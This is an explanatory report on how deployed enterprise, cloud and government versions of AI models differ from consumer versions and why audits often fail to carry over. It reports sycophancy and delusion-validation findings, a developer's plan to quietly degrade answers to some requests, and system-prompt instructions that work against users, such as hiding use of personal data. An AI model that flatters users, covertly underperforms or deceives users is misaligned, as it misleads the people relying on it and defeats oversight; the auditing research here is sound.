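# Transparency and auditing of enterprise and consumer versions of AI models used by organisations and governments

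## Consumer, enterprise and government versions of an AI model

Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, come in several versions. The most familiar is the consumer version, an app or website such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that anyone can sign up for, free or by subscription. Organisations usually buy an enterprise version, which has its own contract, settings, data rules and administrators. Public bodies can also buy government versions, which are reserved for them and run on approved or classified computer systems. One brand name often covers all of these. A hospital pharmacist and a teenager doing homework may both say they use ChatGPT, even though the instructions, the filters and sometimes the underlying model are different.

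Independent researchers can access some versions of an AI model far more easily than others, so they mostly test the consumer app or the API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to the model and get a reply without using the app. Their findings may not apply to a product that summarises patients' notes or sorts benefits claims, because it may differ from the versions they tested, and outsiders often cannot find out by how much.

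### The model and the deployed system

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the design for computing with them. Training determines the numbers, which usually stay fixed afterwards. A model snapshot is one such fixed set, often identified by a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 in OpenAI's API documentation.

People use a deployed system, which is the model plus everything else that shapes what they see. When someone types a question into a workplace assistant, the software around the model puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions written by the developer or the customer. The software may also fetch documents and add them to the question, which is called retrieval. A safety filter, which is a separate program, may check the text and block it. The model then computes a reply, and another filter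 may check that reply before it appears on the screen.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system or a near-synonym and only 43 of an AI model, many of them vague about where one stops and the other starts. The paper proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture. It classifies borderline items by whether they are central to producing outputs, whether training changes them, and whether they usually stay fixed after release. Weights meet all three criteria, but a system prompt is not part of the model because it is only text, even though it may steer every reply. Two organisations can therefore run the same model snapshot and still have quite different systems. Fine-tuning, the further training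 of an existing model on chosen examples, changes the weights and so, by this reasoning, changes the model.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act gives model providers and system providers separate obligations. The distinction also helps determine who is at fault and whether a remedy works. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court found that the app's own components had drawn the material out of the underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but these were changes to the service, and the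 data may have remained embedded in the model.

### Seven routes to the same model

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each route. Contracts vary, and the last column varies most.

| Route | Who sets it up | Who can open an account | Who can see the records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | Anyone | The user and the developer |
| API | The customer's programmers, using the developer's computers | Programmers and organisations that accept the terms | The customer, and the developer for a limited time |
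| Enterprise workspace | The developer, with settings chosen by the customer's administrators | People whom the customer admits | The customer's authorised staff, and the developer within the contract's limits |
| Cloud company's hosted copy | The cloud company, with the customer building on top | The cloud company's customers | The customer, sometimes the cloud company, usually not the developer |
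| Reseller's product | The reseller, with some choices left to the customer | The reseller's customers and their staff | The customer and the reseller, depending on the contract |
| Government-approved cloud | The developer or cloud company, with the agency's administrators | Staff of public bodies | The agency, and the supplier within the contract's limits |
| Classified network | The agency and its cleared suppliers | Cleared staff | Whoever the agency permits |

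Researchers like the API because it is cheap to query and lets them control settings that app users cannot, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness in the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, objects that people who use chatbots never interact with the API. API use can also leave limited records. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and replies. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, with some exceptions, in which case the only full record may be one that the customer chose to make.

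In an enterprise workspace, the employer controls access to the data. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train its models on business customers' data by default, and users are members, administrators or owners. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only workspace owners can let someone read the logs of conversation messages. Chats that an employee locks with a PIN still go into those logs. The log service keeps entries for 30 days, and a customer that wants a longer record has to download and store it.

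Outsiders can sometimes get their own enterprise account. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used five ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. But a new account shows the product much as the developer ships it, without the instructions, documents and settings that another customer has added.

When a cloud company hosts a model, the developer may have no role in handling customers' data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or replies. Customers choose how much data AWS may keep, but for some models their choice is limited. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer that wants to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 must normally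 let AWS store prompts and replies for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, though Anthropic does not receive them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and also keeps customers' prompts from OpenAI, but authorised Microsoft employees may look at samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

However, the name of the cloud service does not always show which company processes a customer's prompts. In *Clarification Need*, a customer's question on a Microsoft forum, Meyer (2026) cites Microsoft documentation according to which Claude models bought through Microsoft's Foundry service run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. In that case, Anthropic processes the prompts.

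Organisations can also get AI models through resellers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word and Excel, can use models from more than one developer, and each customer's administrator can switch Anthropic's models on or off. The switch is on by default for customers who joined after 25 March 2026 in the EU, the UK or an EFTA country. In a July 2026 notice, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, Microsoft told administrators that models operated by OpenAI itself would become available to eligible customers on 24 July unless they opted out. Two councils with the same Copilot licence may therefore be sending their text to different companies, and one may have switched only because it did not opt out.

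Government clouds are often separate editions of commercial products. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had gained FedRAMP authorisation at the "Moderate" level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes these as versions of the commercial products that initially lack some features. By August, federal agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through that route, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Microsoft also sells Copilot in a government cloud, and says that administrators there configure the assistant and monitor its use. FedRAMP authorisation covers security and does not test whether a model treats claimants fairly.

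The public knows least about model versions on classified networks, which are separate from the internet and open only to people with clearance. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, a version that agencies host in their own Microsoft cloud, it was still evaluating a move into Microsoft's classified regions (*Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Gov is another product for national security customers.

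### Audits, auditors and levels of access

In an audit, someone who did not build a system examines it against a stated question or standard. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adds that the work should be systematic and that the auditor should report the results to those with a stake in them. The paper separates audits of the developer as an organisation, audits of a model before release, and audits of applications built on the model, and argues that the three have to inform one another. For example, a model that passes its tests before release can still go into a badly designed product.

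*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) groups the people who audit AI systems by the access they typically get. A company's internal teams can inspect the model and its training, but they are the least independent because they answer to the company they are checking. Trusted outside auditors get controlled, partial access, and regulators may get partial or full access. Academics, civil society groups and ordinary users who report failures can usually only question the system and study its answers.

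Journalists also audit AI systems. ProPublica, a news organisation, investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, because its scores were calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has set a standard first. The definition of an audit therefore needs to include a standard.

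The standard terms for an auditor's access to a model come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune it to look for abilities that normal use does not bring out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes degrees of grey-box access between the two. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company developed and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. The paper argues that black-box testing misses rare failures, because no one can try every input, and that it makes the parts of a system hard to examine separately. If an assistant refuses a question, for example, a black-box tester may be unable to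 tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because querying a system gives an auditor concrete evidence of how that particular system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, and the second is perhaps more pressing for deployed systems. White-box access to a model at the developer's offices would reveal a great deal about its weights, but it would not show the system prompt a customer wrote or what the model does under it.

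### The benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a council's benefits office gives its caseworkers an AI assistant. A software company built the assistant on a well-known model, which it rents through a cloud company. The software company also wrote the system prompt, set the safety filter and connected the assistant to the office's guidance documents. When a caseworker pastes in a claimant's letter, the assistant summarises it and suggests paying the claim, asking for more evidence or referring the claim for a fraud check.

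Meanwhile, a university team tests the consumer app with the same brand by sending it pairs of letters that are identical except for the claimant's name. The app suggests a fraud check more often when the name sounds foreign. A local newspaper asks the council whether its claimants are being treated the same way.

Outsiders can't tell whether the office's assistant shares the consumer app's bias. If the bias comes from the model's weights and the office runs the same snapshot, the assistant may well share it. If it comes from the consumer app's instructions, the assistant may be free of it. The office's system prompt could reduce the bias, or worsen it by telling the model to be alert to fraud. The guidance documents might also introduce a different bias that no test of the consumer app would find.

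The information needed to compare a council's AI tool with the consumer version is split among four parties. The council knows what it bought and perhaps the brand of the model. The software company knows the system prompt and the name of the model it rents. The cloud company knows which copy of the model is running. The developer knows how that copy relates to its consumer app but, when the model is supplied through a service like Amazon's, cannot see the council's prompts or the replies.

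The university team could try to build a replica. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) says that auditors who do this should know which model the chatbot runs on and what its system prompt is, and should not use the replica to judge anything that extra filters control. Its example of a good candidate is Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot whose underlying model was publicly known and whose system prompt a user might extract through conversation. The benefits assistant is a poor candidate because the team does not have its system prompt and cannot access the assistant to try to extract it. The framework also advises auditors to test how closely a replica matches the original, which the team cannot do without that access.

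Even the first step, identifying which model is running, is difficult. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* studied chat products that its researchers could open, but it still had to match each one to its nearest API model using documentation, on-screen names and release announcements, because developers do not generally reveal which snapshot produced a given reply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that many updates also happen silently, so a correct match may be wrong a few months later.

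The quickest way to answer the newspaper would be to run the university's letters through the office's assistant, which the office could probably do in an afternoon. The university cannot run this test itself, and if the office reported finding no bias, the newspaper would have to trust that result.

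## How a deployed version comes to differ from the public one

The council's assistant and the consumer app with the same brand may differ in eight layers. A few involve the model itself, and the rest involve the software and rules around it. The table shows who usually controls each layer and how much of it an outsider can see.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
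| Model snapshot and update schedule | The developer, and the cloud company or administrator that chooses among its models | The brand and often a version name, rarely the exact snapshot |
| Custom training | The developer, or a customer with its own training data | Only what the developer or customer announces |
| System prompt | The developer in a consumer app, a software company or customer elsewhere | Some consumer prompts, few others |
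| Safety filters | The developer or cloud company, sometimes with exceptions for approved customers | A general description, and refusals in the versions they can open |
| Retrieval | The customer or its software supplier | Perhaps the documents, but not which passages the software fetches |
| Tools and memory | The developer supplies them, and administrators and users switch them on | The product's feature list |
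| Routing between models | The developer or software supplier | Notices and log entries, where the supplier provides them |
| Monitoring and data retention | The parties to the contract | Standard terms, but not negotiated exceptions |

### Model snapshots and update schedules

Some customers receive a new model later than others. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a review by the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. Nextgov/FCW reported that the model reached the approved version of ChatGPT Enterprise that federal agencies use around 4 August. A researcher who tested the newest public model in late July was testing a model that federal staff did not yet have through that service.

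According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government*, new models usually arrive in that product within two days of their commercial release, once Google's cloud service can supply them. Agencies receive them automatically. A new model does not need its own FedRAMP audit, because the authorisation covers the cloud infrastructure. This saves agencies a long wait, but an agency could test its assistant with one model and find staff using another a few days later. Agencies that want advance notice or an opt-in have to ask Anthropic.

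Staff in the same agency may also have access to different models. The cheapest seats, which are the default in Anthropic's offer to federal agencies, include the Sonnet and Haiku models but not the more capable Opus ones. The public can learn little from a published test of Opus about the answers that an official with one of these seats receives.

Still, these are the ordinary commercial models, and many government products use them. ChatGPT Gov launched in January 2025 with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and many features of ChatGPT Enterprise. In December 2026, OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to eligible state and local agencies in California. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* mentions faster processing of government applications as a possible benefit, and the benefits office does similar work. When an agency uses an ordinary model, public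 tests of that model are relevant evidence if the tester had the same snapshot. Outsiders usually can't confirm that the snapshots match, and a hosting company could even supply a different model from the one it advertises.

### Custom training

Some customers get a model that the public cannot use. A developer can fine-tune an existing model for one customer or group of customers, and some customers can do it themselves. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so copying the customer's settings into a consumer app won't reproduce the result. The same weights produce every answer, so training on one kind of document may also shift the model's answers on other subjects, and the customer will only find out if it tests for this.

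Claude Gov is the best-known example of a custom government model. Anthropic built it for American national security agencies and limits access to people who work in classified environments. Before Claude Gov, government customers could use the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku models through Amazon's cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic says the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at handling intelligence documents, languages important to national security and cybersecurity data.

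Refusing less may be sensible here, since an assistant that declines to summarise an analyst's reports is of little use. But Anthropic does not explain how it reduced refusals. Further training is the most likely explanation for a model described as custom-built, though a different system prompt or looser filters could also have this effect.

Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results, and no system card for Claude Gov appears to be public. A modified model can score differently on the same tests, particularly when the developer has deliberately changed how often it refuses. Anthropic publishes how often its public models help with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The public has neither figure for Claude Gov, so it has to take the company's word that the changes were safe.

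In similar language, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform, which 3 million civilian and military personnel use. "Custom" could mean new weights, or an ordinary model with a different system prompt and stricter data rules. Only new weights would make public tests of the underlying model out of date.

### System prompts

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model's weights. The developer writes the consumer app's prompt, and some developers publish it. Anthropic does so for its Claude app, which lets outsiders follow the changes. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, compared two versions and noticed that the newer one no longer encouraged Claude to end a conversation after giving an abusive user one warning. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison for a prompt that a company or council uses internally.

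A system prompt can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested one snapshot through the API with no system prompt and again with a near-final version of the consumer app's prompt. It turned off the extra safeguards that it uses in production, so the prompt was the main difference between the two tests. The questions covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without the prompt and 99.53% with it, so the share of harmful responses fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200. The prompt also led the model to refuse 0.34% of harmless requests, up from none.

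The difference can be greater in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the earlier Claude Fable 5 includes simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in 58% of them on the API and in 96% with the consumer app's prompt. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 6 percentage points, but the gap is much larger. Fable 5's safety filters probably explain little of it, because the same weights without those filters scored 54% on the API.

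The benefit depends on the prompt and the model. In simulated conversations about child safety, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% with the consumer prompt and 92% without it. Anthropic also found that its prompt did little to stop Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer filters, from validating self-harm as a way of coping.

An organisation that builds on the API does not automatically get the consumer app's instructions. Anthropic's consumer prompt, for example, tells the model to direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline, while the model without that prompt may still mention one that has closed. A clinic that builds on the API could therefore give patients the closed helpline's number. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but outsiders can't see whether they do. Anthropic's experiments do not measure any particular clinic's product,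 which would have its own prompt and might do better or worse than either version tested.

Some system prompts include instructions that work against the product's users. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. Nearly all the products had at least one instruction that protected users, but roughly 40% also had at least one that worked against users' interests. One prompt instructed the model to use personal information in its replies without revealing that it was doing so. Only 24% of the products had protective instructions in all eight areas studied, which included privacy, truthfulness and fairness.

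The review examined the instructions developers gave their models but did not measure how often the models followed them. Its findings are still a good reason to want to read a product's prompt before trusting the product. Lin and colleagues accept that companies have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret, such as making attacks harder, and suggest that independent auditors review the prompts in confidence.

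### Safety filters and routing between models

Developers can also sell the same weights with different filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 is available to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. With the later 5.1 models, Anthropic relaxed some filters for life scientists it had verified. It also used Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a tool that looks for weaknesses in software and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. One company's employees may therefore use the same weights under stricter filters in chat than in their security software.

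The product also determines what happens after a filter flags a request. In the consumer app, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched, and tells the user. This is a form of routing, in which software chooses which model answers. On the API, the software blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but the customer can turn on an automatic switch to another model or write its own. A pharmacist using the app might therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, while the same question is blocked in a hospital system that uses the API's default settings.

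*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article, describes how Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model fell to 94th place. The second figure is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, but it is closer to what API customers experience if they have not set up a second model to answer blocked questions.

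How often the switch happens depends on the work. Anthropic said it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, saw it in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions. For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that counting tasks that needed another model as failures lowered the model's overall index only from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, though, 195 of 262 tasks needed another model, and the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. An office that drafts letters would probably notice little, but a different model could answer many of the questions asked by a hospital laboratory or a government security team.

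Users can only take account of a switch if they know about it. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it had one restriction that users could not see, which applied to requests about building advanced AI models, such as designing the computer systems that train them. According to the original wording of the 319-page system card, quoted by Willison, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

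AI researchers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy the next day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the app would now visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8, that the API would give a reason for refusing them, and that the company had apologised. The article describes the original restriction as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the wording Willison quoted ruled that out. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change in its list of corrections. It kept the restriction itself, partly to avoid helping foreign adversaries catch up with American AI.

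Outside testers would have struggled to discover the original restriction. A refusal or a change of model leaves evidence, but a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Researchers were able to find out about the restriction and complain because Anthropic had disclosed it in a public system card. If a software supplier put a similar restriction into a council's assistant, there might be no public document that disclosed it.

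### Retrieval, tools and memory

The customer has the most control over the documents that its AI system uses. If the retrieval software finds an outdated policy, the model may present outdated information as current. Two councils with the same assistant can give different advice because only one has removed outdated policies from its files.

Tools let a model do things such as search a database, run a program or send an email. Administrators often decide which ones staff can use. The system prompt may tell the model how to use them, and these instructions can cause errors. One prompt that Lin and colleagues reviewed told the model to assume a command had worked when it did not see the expected output. In a council's case-management system, an instruction like that could leave a caseworker believing the assistant had saved a claimant's evidence when it had not.

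Employees can add further variation. In ChatGPT Gov, staff can build their own versions of the assistant, called custom GPTs, and share them with colleagues. An auditor who examines the agency's main assistant may miss a custom GPT that one team built and relies on every day.

Some assistants also remember previous conversations or a user's preferences. Researchers often test with new accounts so that earlier chats do not affect the results. This makes the tests easier to repeat, but it leaves out the effect of anything an assistant has stored over months of work with one official. A caseworker who has often asked for help with fraud referrals might get different suggestions than a colleague who has not.

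### Monitoring and data retention

Monitoring usually doesn't change a model's replies, but it affects whether anyone notices a bad one. Anthropic's production safeguards include reviewing and investigating use afterwards, but where Anthropic never receives the prompts, as on Amazon's service, Amazon or the customer has to do this. A hospital would have good reason to keep its prompts from the developer, but the developer is probably more likely to discover and fix a failure in its consumer app than the same failure in the hospital's private system.

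Retention rules also affect which models people can test and use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want its secret questions kept under the model's 30-day retention rule. An organisation with strict confidentiality rules might choose another model for the same reason, even if Fable 5 had better safety results.

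### Auditing the whole chain

Checking each layer separately may not be enough. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors should examine how the parts of an AI system affect one another, a chain of effects they call a cascade. One part may add information, another may change the model's behaviour, and others may personalise, block or reformat the result. As with the benefits assistant, each company can usually see only its own part.

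Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The system retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and working late, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The software then gives the chatbot a crisis plan, which shapes its reply. The company ends up with a formal report about someone who may only have had a bad day. Each part could have worked roughly as its designer intended. Testing the chatbot's model alone would miss the problem, which began with the retrieved messages and the crisis classification.

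Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which it is hard to tell which ingredient caused a bad taste. The parts a system uses can also change from one request to the next. If the crisis service had classified the message differently, the system would have used other parts, and an auditor who examined only those might have found nothing wrong. AI agents, which choose their own tools as they work, make it harder to predict which parts will be used.

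Publishing a model's weights would not expose the other parts of the chain. Testing the finished product shows their combined effect but may not reveal the cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want cascade audits to supplement tests of models and products.

Neumann and Singh argue persuasively about where problems can hide, but they do not measure how often cascades cause harm, and they leave the methods for tracing them to future research. A full audit could also be expensive, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added part. It would require several companies to share information, and some of it, such as safety instructions, could help attackers if it became public. For a small council, it seems reasonable to test the finished assistant first and trace the chain only if the results look wrong. Testing would be enough to show that claimants are being treated unfairly,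 though the council would need to trace the chain to work out who has to fix it.

### Where the benefits assistant could go wrong

The benefits assistant could differ from the consumer app in any of these ways. The software company may rent an older snapshot, or it may have fine-tuned the model on the office's past decisions. If caseworkers were more suspicious of claimants with foreign names, the fine-tuned model could have learned the same bias. A filter might block a letter that mentions a suicide attempt, so the caseworker would get no summary and the claimant would wait longer. The consumer app might have summarised the same letter.

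A developer's published bias scores would not rule out these problems. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a standard test of social bias, and the model wrongly chose the stereotyped person in only 51 of nearly 30,000 cases. But it ran the test without a system prompt, and the benefits assistant has one that may tell it to look for fraud. In another test, a user asked Mythos 5 to infer people's ethnicity from identity photographs and apply different fraud checks to different groups. The model refused, but a real benefits office is unlikely to ask for discrimination so openly.

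Instructions that sound reasonable may still create risk. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to suggest a fraud check when identity documents are incomplete, and the retrieval software finds an old guidance note that wrongly treats foreign birth certificates as incomplete. The assistant would then refer more people born abroad for fraud checks, even if the model had no bias against foreign names. Someone who read only the prompt or only the note could miss the problem, because the prompt's rule seems sensible and the note might look like a harmless leftover.

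The university's letters might not reveal this problem even if the council ran them through the real assistant, because they differ only in the claimant's name and the error depends on the birth certificate. The test would need pairs of complete applications, with the same facts and equally valid documents from different countries.

If the results for those applications differed, the software company could look for the cause by changing one part at a time. It could rerun the applications without the old guidance note, then with the note but without the fraud instruction. If the difference disappeared in both cases, the note and the instruction together would have caused it, and the council could fix it by correcting the note. If the difference remained in both, the company would have to check the model and its fine-tuning. For these tests, the company would need the council's documents and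 the cloud company's confirmation that the snapshot had not changed between runs.

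## How far test results carry over from one version to another

The software company could change one piece of the benefits assistant at a time. Outside researchers rarely can, so they test a model or interface they can reach, usually the API, as a stand-in for the one they want to know about. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers worked mainly through APIs.

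Several teams have checked how well a developer's API stands in for its chat product, the website or app where people type to the model. They sent the same prompts to the API and to a consumer or enterprise account on the chat product. The answers often differed. Some differences were too small to matter and others were large, and they did not all go in the same direction.

### Nine standard tests

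*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford University, reports tests of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent nearly 1,500 prompts to each system, five times through the API and five times through the chat product.

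To make the two routes comparable, the researchers switched off memory, saved history and, for ChatGPT and Claude, tools such as web search. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so they instructed the model not to use it on either route. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so an unannounced update was unlikely to affect only one route. The same program scored both sets of answers, and a manual check of 1,280 of its decisions found 17 mistakes.

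Every system scored lower through its chat product than through its API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The table gives the average score of the seven systems on each test.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | API (%) | Chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 99.0 | 98.6 |
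| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible end to a scene | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU | Answer questions from many academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| BBQ | Answer without relying on social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall expert facts | 49.9 | 46.0 |
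| AITA | Avoid telling both sides of a quarrel that they are right | 79.1 | 67.2 |

The gap is negligible for school science and almost 12 points for AITA, a test of sycophancy. AITA is named after "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The model reads each side's account of the same quarrel and fails if it tells both writers that they did nothing wrong. Without this test, the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

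The gap between versions was much larger for some individual systems than on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the AITA pairs through the API and 44.2% in the app. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in the chat product, where its answers also varied a good deal from one run to the next. In a few cases the chat product did better. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, relied on stereotypes slightly less there than through the API.

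Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that switching between the API and the chat product can reduce performance as much as going back a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on average in the chat product than on the API. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on the API, but that figure counts differences in either direction. GPT 5.4 Instant scored lower than the older model on eight of the nine tests and 1.3 points lower overall, so a customer who went back to the older version would have lost nothing on average.

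The team also ranked the seven systems by their API scores and by their chat scores, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average over the nine tests was 0.52. It was only 0.07 on the maths problems, because every system scored between about 98% and 99% through the API and tiny changes were enough to reorder them. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where API scores ran from 14% to 63%. If one model scores much higher than another through the API, it will probably also do better in a product. But an organisation choosing between models that are a point apart on a leaderboard has little reason to expect the same order in the products it buys.

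The chat products were also a little less consistent. When the team asked the same question twice, the two API answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chat products.

### Trying to close the gap

If the system prompt caused these differences, researchers could fix the problem by adding the chat product's prompt to their API requests. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using copies of the prompts that had circulated publicly. It barely helped. Across 45 combinations of system and test, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (The 45 gaps in the paper's own table average out lower, at about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but this leads to the same conclusion.)

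In some cases the circulated prompt widened the gap between the API and the product. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 79.2% of the AITA pairs through the API and 68.1% in the app. With the prompt, its API score rose to 88.0%. Changing the randomness of the replies or the amount of reasoning did not explain the gaps either.

System prompts can still have large effects on safety, as Anthropic found in its own tests with a near-final version of its real prompt (see the previous section). The circulated copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the chat products may have differed from the API in other layers. A researcher who pastes a leaked prompt into the API has not recreated the product, and may be no closer to it.

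The study may not have used the same model snapshots in the API as in the chat products, so part of the gap may come from different weights. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every question went into a fresh chat, as the main text states, or whether the 200 stereotype questions went through one running session with earlier questions still in view, as an appendix states. When the team repeated the stereotype test on two systems with a fresh chat for each question, the scores hardly changed, going from 84.0% to 83.1% for Claude Haiku and from 93.9% to 93.7% for GPT 5.3 Instant.

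### Flattery and delusion

AITA showed the largest gap in the Stanford tests. Klem and Peters studied the same kind of behaviour on a much larger scale. They used prompts from the same Reddit forum to collect 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They looked for four kinds of sycophancy: validating a user who was in the wrong, softening criticism, accepting the user's slanted description of events, and siding with both parties to a quarrel.

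With the four kinds pooled, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the app and 63.6% through the API. Claude's figures were 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini's were 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app (60.5%) than through the API (68.3%). It also had the largest difference in the study, on two-sided quarrels, where it sided with both parties in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the API.

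The main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers sent each prompt to the apps three times and reached the same statistical conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons when they analysed each round separately. It is less clear what the results mean for users, because a model that breaks bad news gently counts as sycophantic on this scale, and some people would consider that polite. The study also used single messages about personal quarrels, which are different from a caseworker's questions about a claim.

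Results can differ again in long conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They used 14 opening messages on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, mania and home-made scientific theories, and tried each one on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT app. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants pasted messages between it and the app by hand. Two research assistants then graded every reply for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

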